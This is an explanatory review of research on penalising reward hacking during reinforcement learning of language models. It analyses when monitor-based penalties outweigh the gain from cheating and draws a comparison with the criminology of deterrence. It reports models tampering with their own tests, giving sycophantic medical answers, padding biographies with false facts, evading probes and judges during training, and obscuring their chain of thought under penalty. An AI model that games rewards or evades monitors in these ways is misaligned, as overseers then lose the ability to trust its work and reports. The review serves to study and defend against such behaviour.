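| Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia | No apparent effect on gun homicides |
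| Adult instead of juvenile courts from age 18 in Florida | Very small fall in offending, not statistically significant |
| At least 25 years in prison for a third serious offence in California | Arrests about 20% lower among people with two such convictions than among comparable people with one |
| Threat of a short jail term for not paying a court fine, in a randomised trial | Substantially more people paid |

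Nagin infers that lengthening an already long sentence achieves little, but that a short, nearly certain one can be effective. He also stresses that certainty works only if the consequence is unpleasant enough to deter. The audits without fines fit this point, since they merely corrected the score and had only a small effect.

He attributes the power of certainty to the social consequences of arrest, which can include losing one's reputation, job or family's respect, however light the sentence. In Becker's model, the explanation is instead that offenders enjoy risk. Neither explanation applies to a policy, which has no reputation to lose and whose average update is risk-neutral. Rare severe audits seem to have done badly because they made training noisy and supplied less information about quality. Larger batches would reduce the noise and might therefore make rare audits more effective on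 a policy, a change with no equivalent in how people respond to punishment.

Most research on deterrence also concerns threats, which can work on people who have never been punished. A policy learns from penalties only after the audit has penalised one of its own replies. The closest human comparison is the effect of punishment on people who have experienced it. Nagin and his co-authors found that prison, compared with sentences served outside prison, either made no difference to later offending or slightly increased it.

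## When does penalising detected cheating work?

A monitor is cheaper to run than an audit and can score every output, so it can catch cheating far more often. But it misses some cheating and flags some honest work, and the policy may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

### From a verdict to an update

When a monitor flags an output as cheating, designers can subtract a penalty from its reward, replace the reward with a more accurate one, or exclude the output from the training update.

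Suppose a policy writes four programs for one task. One is correct, one passes the tests by cheating, and two fail. A pass earns 3 points, and any program that compiles earns 0.5. If the monitor flags only the cheating program, GRPO produces these advantages:

| Treatment of the flagged program | Correct program | Cheating program | Each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Penalty of 1.5 | 1.51 | 0.30 | −0.90 |
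| Penalty of 3 | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Penalty of 6 | 1.41 | −1.41 | 0 |
| Reward replaced with that of a failure | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Discarded | 1.41 | no update | −0.71 |

A penalty of 3 exactly cancels what the program gained by cheating, so it has the same effect as replacing the reward. With a penalty of 1.5, training still reinforces the cheating.

Small penalties do even less on a task that the policy cannot solve. If the other three programs fail, the cheating program earns 2 points after a penalty of 1.5, and each failure earns 0.5. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the cheating program gets an advantage of 1.73, the same as with no penalty. In a group like this, a penalty smaller than the gain from cheating has no effect.

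### Cheating compared with trying

Wong and colleagues tested monitors on three tasks with built-in loopholes. They trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with about 4 billion parameters, ten times under each condition. In a coding task, a program could interfere with its own test. In a medical task, the model earned 1 point for agreeing with a physician's answer and half a point for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion. In a biography task, the reward gave double weight to detail, and the model learned to add false facts. The model learned to cheat on all three tasks without hints or prior examples.

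For the coding task, they used the rewards in the example above and a standard penalty of 3. They first simulated monitors of known accuracy by reversing 10%, 30% or 50% of the true labels at random, so the errors had no pattern for the model to learn.

With the 90% monitor, a cheating program earns 0.5 + 3 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 points on average. When cheating typically took off, the model was solving about 35% of problems. An honest attempt therefore earns 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25 points, so trying pays better. (This assumes that the monitor wrongly flags 10% of all honest attempts. Wong and colleagues mention only false alarms on correct programs, which would raise the figure to about 1.45.)

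The same comparison works for other tasks. Let b be the reward for passing, s the chance that an honest attempt passes, and F the penalty. If the monitor flags a share d of cheating outputs and a share a of honest ones, cheating earns less than trying when

$$F\,(d-a) \;>\; (1-s)\,b$$

This resembles Becker's condition for deterrence, except that false alarms weaken the penalty and honest success reduces the gain from cheating. With the 90% monitor, the left side is 2.4 and the right side is 1.95. With the 70% monitor, the left side is only 1.2, so cheating still yields more reward on average. The two sides are equal when the monitor is 82.5% accurate.

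### Accuracy before and during training

Wong and colleagues also tested two real monitors. One was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, and the other was a judge, a 235-billion-parameter language model that reads the program. Most training runs still ended in cheating with either monitor. The simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy matched or beat real monitors of equal or higher accuracy at limiting cheating and preserving programming ability.

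Part of the explanation is that overall accuracy also includes the probe's verdicts on honest programs. In tests before training, the probe was 76% accurate but caught only 51% of cheating programs and flagged 10% of honest ones. According to the formula, a penalty of 3 was too small for that probe from the start.

The judge's failure is better evidence that a monitor's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well it will deter cheating. The judge was 86% accurate, caught 67% of cheating programs and flagged 3.5% of honest ones, so its d − a was 0.64, compared with 0.40 for the simulated 70% monitor. It should have deterred cheating better than that monitor, but it did not. Training against a monitor can teach a model to evade it, and in three runs the judge's accuracy fell by 43%.

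Three other judges, which had played no part in those runs, lost 30% to 34% of their accuracy on the same programs, so a second judge may not be an independent check. More capable judges held up better during training. One of them, GLM 5.1, was almost exactly as accurate as the original judge before training, but models trained with it solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for models trained with the original judge.

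Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) saw a larger decline in *HACKTRACE*, where they trained Qwen3-8B against a monitor that scored programs by the words they contained. At first, this monitor scored a cheating program above an honest one 96% of the time. By step 240, that figure had fallen to 14%, and 46% of passing programs cheated. A second monitor, which read the model's activations and was not used in this training run, still flagged 96% of the cheating programs.

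A monitor can deteriorate even when the policy doesn't cheat. In one of Wong and colleagues' runs, a probe with a low threshold prevented cheating completely. But when they later tested the probe on known examples of cheating, it caught only 48% of them, down from 89%. A training run without detected cheating therefore doesn't show that the monitor still works.

Similar problems arise when designers penalise a model for its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. Wong and colleagues cite 2025 work by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, which found that such penalties could fail to stop the cheating while making the reasoning less revealing. This is a reason to keep the chain of thought out of the reward, so that it remains useful for monitoring.

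### How large the penalty must be

Jiang and colleagues varied the size of the penalty while Qwen3-8B learned to solve competition programming problems. The reward was

$$r = R - \lambda\psi$$

where R is 1 if the program passes the visible tests and 0 otherwise, ψ is the monitor's score between 0 and 1, and λ is the penalty's weight. They compared a monitor that reads the activations produced while the model writes its program with a self-report probe. The probe asks the model whether it answered truthfully, supplies the answer "Yes", and reads the resulting activations.

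Some runs also included problems with a deliberately wrong answer in the visible tests, so no honest program could pass. The team evaluated every policy on 60 new problems with sound tests. Without a penalty, 82% to 85% of passing programs cheated, and about 8% of attempts passed honestly. The penalties changed these figures as follows:

| Weight λ | Wrong tests in training | Cheating among passes: activation monitor | Cheating among passes: self-report probe | Honest passes per attempt: activation monitor | Honest passes per attempt: self-report probe |
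|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | yes | 81.3% | 52.5% | 9.5% | 17.3% |
| 1 | yes | 29.8% | 38.8% | 23.1% | 20.7% |
| 10 | yes | 2.7% | 4.4% | 27.4% | 28.5% |
| 2 | no | 2.4% | 15.5% | 28.7% | 29.2% |
| 10 | no | 4.7% | 3.8% | 28.7% | 26.7% |

(For the self-report probe at a weight of 2, an appendix gives 2.8% instead of 15.5%, based on fewer runs.)

The weaker penalties failed because a detected shortcut could still earn more than an honest failure. With a penalty weight of 0.5, the activation monitor's score averaged 0.88 for cheating programs that passed and 0.16 for programs that failed. Their average rewards were 1 − 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.56 and 0 − 0.5 × 0.16 = −0.08. On a problem with a wrong test, cheating still earned the most reward even though the monitor detected it.

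An honest program never passes such a problem, so s is 0 and the general condition requires a weight above 1 divided by the difference between the two average scores. At a weight of 1, the activation monitor's scores were 0.89 and 0.05, giving a threshold of about 1.2. The self-report probe's scores were 0.67 and 0.13, giving a threshold of about 1.9. Both thresholds lie between the weights that let some cheating through and those that mostly prevented it. However, the team tested weights of 1 or less only with wrong tests in the training set, and a weight of 2 only without them.

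This comparison of rewards doesn't explain all the results. At a weight of 0.5, the activation monitor imposed a larger penalty on cheating than the self-report probe did, yet more cheating remained, and Jiang and colleagues don't explain why. At a weight of 1, longer training eliminated cheating with the activation monitor, but with the self-report probe cheating still accounted for 51% of passes.

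The team also encouraged cheating by prompting the model to pass the tests by any means necessary and naming a shortcut as acceptable. When they removed this permission and generated new programs without further training, shortcuts fell from 22% of attempts to 0.9%. Weaker penalties might therefore be enough for models trained with ordinary prompts.

### When the penalty is too large

A large weight also magnifies false alarms. At λ = 10, a score of 0.1 cancels the reward for an honest pass. Late in training on sound tests, the self-report probe's average penalty on honest passes was 1.99, about twice the reward for passing. An empty answer then became more attractive than an honest program. In ten runs that the team continued, the share of empty answers rose from 41% at step 120 to 90% at step 360, and honest passes fell from 18.5% of attempts to 2.2%.

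The activation monitor's average penalty on honest passes was only 0.05, and honest passes stayed much higher, at 21.8% of attempts at step 360. The probe's problem seems to have been its training labels, which omitted many failed shortcuts. After the team retrained it with more complete labels, honest passes averaged 26.2% late in training.

Wong and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they varied the penalty's weight, the monitor's threshold and the form of the penalty. Cheating fell more when the monitor had a larger effect on the total reward, but with probes this also increased the model's incentive to adapt to the monitor. A penalty worth half the reward for a correct program did not stop cheating. When the penalty rose with the probe's score and could reach twice that reward, 40% of runs collapsed into wrong or meaningless answers that the monitor did not flag.

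Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, propose adjusting the weight automatically. They compare a model's replies before and after training to reconstruct the reward it seems to have learned, then isolate the parts of that reward that are unusually high on known examples of reward hacking. If H is the sum of those parts and ε is the highest acceptable average, the weight changes by

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(\mathbb{E}[H]-\epsilon)\big)$$

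where α sets the speed of adjustment. The penalty grows while hacking exceeds the ceiling and shrinks once it falls below. Designers no longer have to guess the right weight, but the method controls only the kinds of hacking that their examples reveal.

### Failed attempts at cheating

Discarding flagged outputs avoids penalising honest work, but it doesn't directly discourage cheating. When Wong and colleagues used the true labels to discard every cheating program, four of ten runs still learned to cheat. The labels counted a program as cheating only if it interfered with the test and passed without solving the problem. Programs that interfered but failed, or that also solved the problem, stayed in the training data. Some of them earned reward, so interfering with the test became more common.

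A monitor trained only on successful exploits can fail to recognise attempted ones. Jiang and colleagues trained several detectors this way and tested them on problems where the model could edit the tests. The detectors scored an attempted shortcut above an honest program for the same problem only 13% to 65% of the time. Detectors trained to recognise attempts, whether or not they succeeded, did so at least about 95% of the time. The difference was smaller when the model could not edit the tests.

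### Why small penalties worked on the number puzzle

In Khalifa and colleagues' number puzzle, a pass earned 1 point, and a detected exploit earned that point minus a penalty of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. An exploit therefore always earned more than an honest failure, as it did under Jiang and colleagues' weaker penalties. All three penalties still kept exploitation below 20%.

The likely reason is that the model could solve most of the puzzles. With perfect detection and no false alarms, the general condition becomes

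$$p > 1 - s$$

where p is the penalty. A penalty of 0.25 deters exploits if honest attempts succeed more than 75% of the time, and a penalty of 0.75 does so if they succeed more than 25% of the time. When trained on clean data, the same model went on to solve about 78% of the puzzles. On puzzles it couldn't solve, exploits would still pay, which may be why some exploitation remained and why larger penalties worked better.

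Khalifa and colleagues compared the penalties with three other remedies. They added warnings to the prompt, used inoculation prompting, or removed the exploits from the fine-tuning data before reinforcement learning. All the remedies kept exploitation below 20%, but they affected honest performance differently:

| Remedy | Puzzles solved honestly | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Mild warning in the prompt | Levelled off near 40% | Knowledge of the loophole |
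| Strict warning in the prompt | Fell to zero | Knowledge of the loophole |
| Inoculation prompting | Fell early, then partly recovered | Knowledge of the loophole |
| Penalty for detected tampering | Recovered and kept improving | A tampering check on every reply |
| Exploits removed from fine-tuning data | Rose to about 78% | The true result for each example, once |

The warnings reduced exploitation faster than the penalties did, but they also damaged honest performance. The low exploitation rate hid this damage, because a policy that neither cheats nor solves any tasks looks successful if designers measure only cheating.

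Designers need access to the true answer only to remove exploits from the fine-tuning data, a fixed set of examples they can check before reinforcement learning begins. To apply the penalty, they only have to compare the returned files with the originals, which reveals any tampering. Rewarding the true result directly would require an exact check of every reply during training.

A file comparison also detects replies that alter the test but solve the puzzle correctly. Khalifa and colleagues' reward formula does not penalise them. Discarding failed in Wong and colleagues' coding task, which suggests that penalising these replies would be safer.

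The penalties also reduced exploits on ordinary programming problems. As the penalty increased, exploits fell from 38% to 15% of passing solutions on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode. The HumanEval rate was still well above the 3% measured before any puzzle training.

### Easier problems and better monitors

The general condition also suggests making honest success more likely instead of increasing the penalty. With a simulated 90% monitor and a penalty of 3, an honest attempt earns more reward on average than cheating once the model solves more than 20% of problems. The model started at exactly that rate on Wong and colleagues' standard coding set. They also built a medium set, where it started at 38%, and an easy set, where it started at 49%.

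Models trained on easier problems cheated less often, with or without a monitor. Without a monitor, models learned to cheat in every run on the standard set and in 60% of runs on the easy set. When cheating appeared on the easy set, it began about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of training on the easy set barely changed the results, so easier problems did more than delay cheating.

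In runs without a monitor, cheating always earned full reward, so the deterrence condition can't explain this effect there. GRPO's group comparison probably can, because a lone success among failures gets a much larger advantage than one of several successes. Honest successes therefore weaken the push towards cheating even when the cheating goes undetected.

Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to the medical and biography tasks. They lowered the monitors' thresholds to catch more cheating and replaced some hard problems with easier ones. They also used a more capable judge and discarded the outputs that the probe flagged instead of penalising them. Compared with training without a monitor, the rate of cheating changed as follows:

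| Task | Monitor | Before the improvements | After the improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | Probe | No reduction | 22.4 points lower |
| Medical questions | Judge | Some reduction | 23.2 points lower |
| Biographies | Probe | No reduction | 9 points lower |
| Biographies | Judge | No reduction | 86.2 points lower |

On the medical task, both improved monitors brought sycophancy down to the level of a model trained without the loophole. The probe did this despite many false alarms. In tests before training, lowering its threshold raised the share of sycophantic replies it caught from 18% to 75%, but also raised the share of other replies it flagged from 10% to 48%. Discarding a good reply wastes training data but doesn't teach the model to avoid such replies, which may be why performance fell by only 1.2 points.

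On biographies, the improved judge eliminated the extreme padding with false facts but did not fully restore accuracy. The verifier supported 32% of the claims in these biographies, compared with 11% after training without a monitor and 49% after training without the loophole. The probe had caught 68% of cheating replies in tests before training, but only about 30% of those that emerged during training.

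### The conditions for a penalty to work

The experiments support penalties when four conditions hold:

- A detected cheat earns less than an honest attempt, including on problems the policy usually fails. Designers can meet this condition with a larger penalty or with problems that the policy solves more often.
- The monitor keeps catching cheating as the policy changes. Designers can check this by auditing a sample of outputs during training, including outputs that the monitor did not flag.
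- The monitor recognises failed attempts at cheating as well as successful ones.
- Honest work still pays after false alarms. If false alarms are common, discarding flagged outputs is safer than penalising them heavily, provided the monitor also flags most failed attempts.

The evidence for these conditions comes from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and from loopholes that the researchers already knew about. A monitor that has never seen examples of a new kind of cheating may not meet the second condition from the start, and a larger penalty cannot make up for cheating that the monitor doesn't detect.
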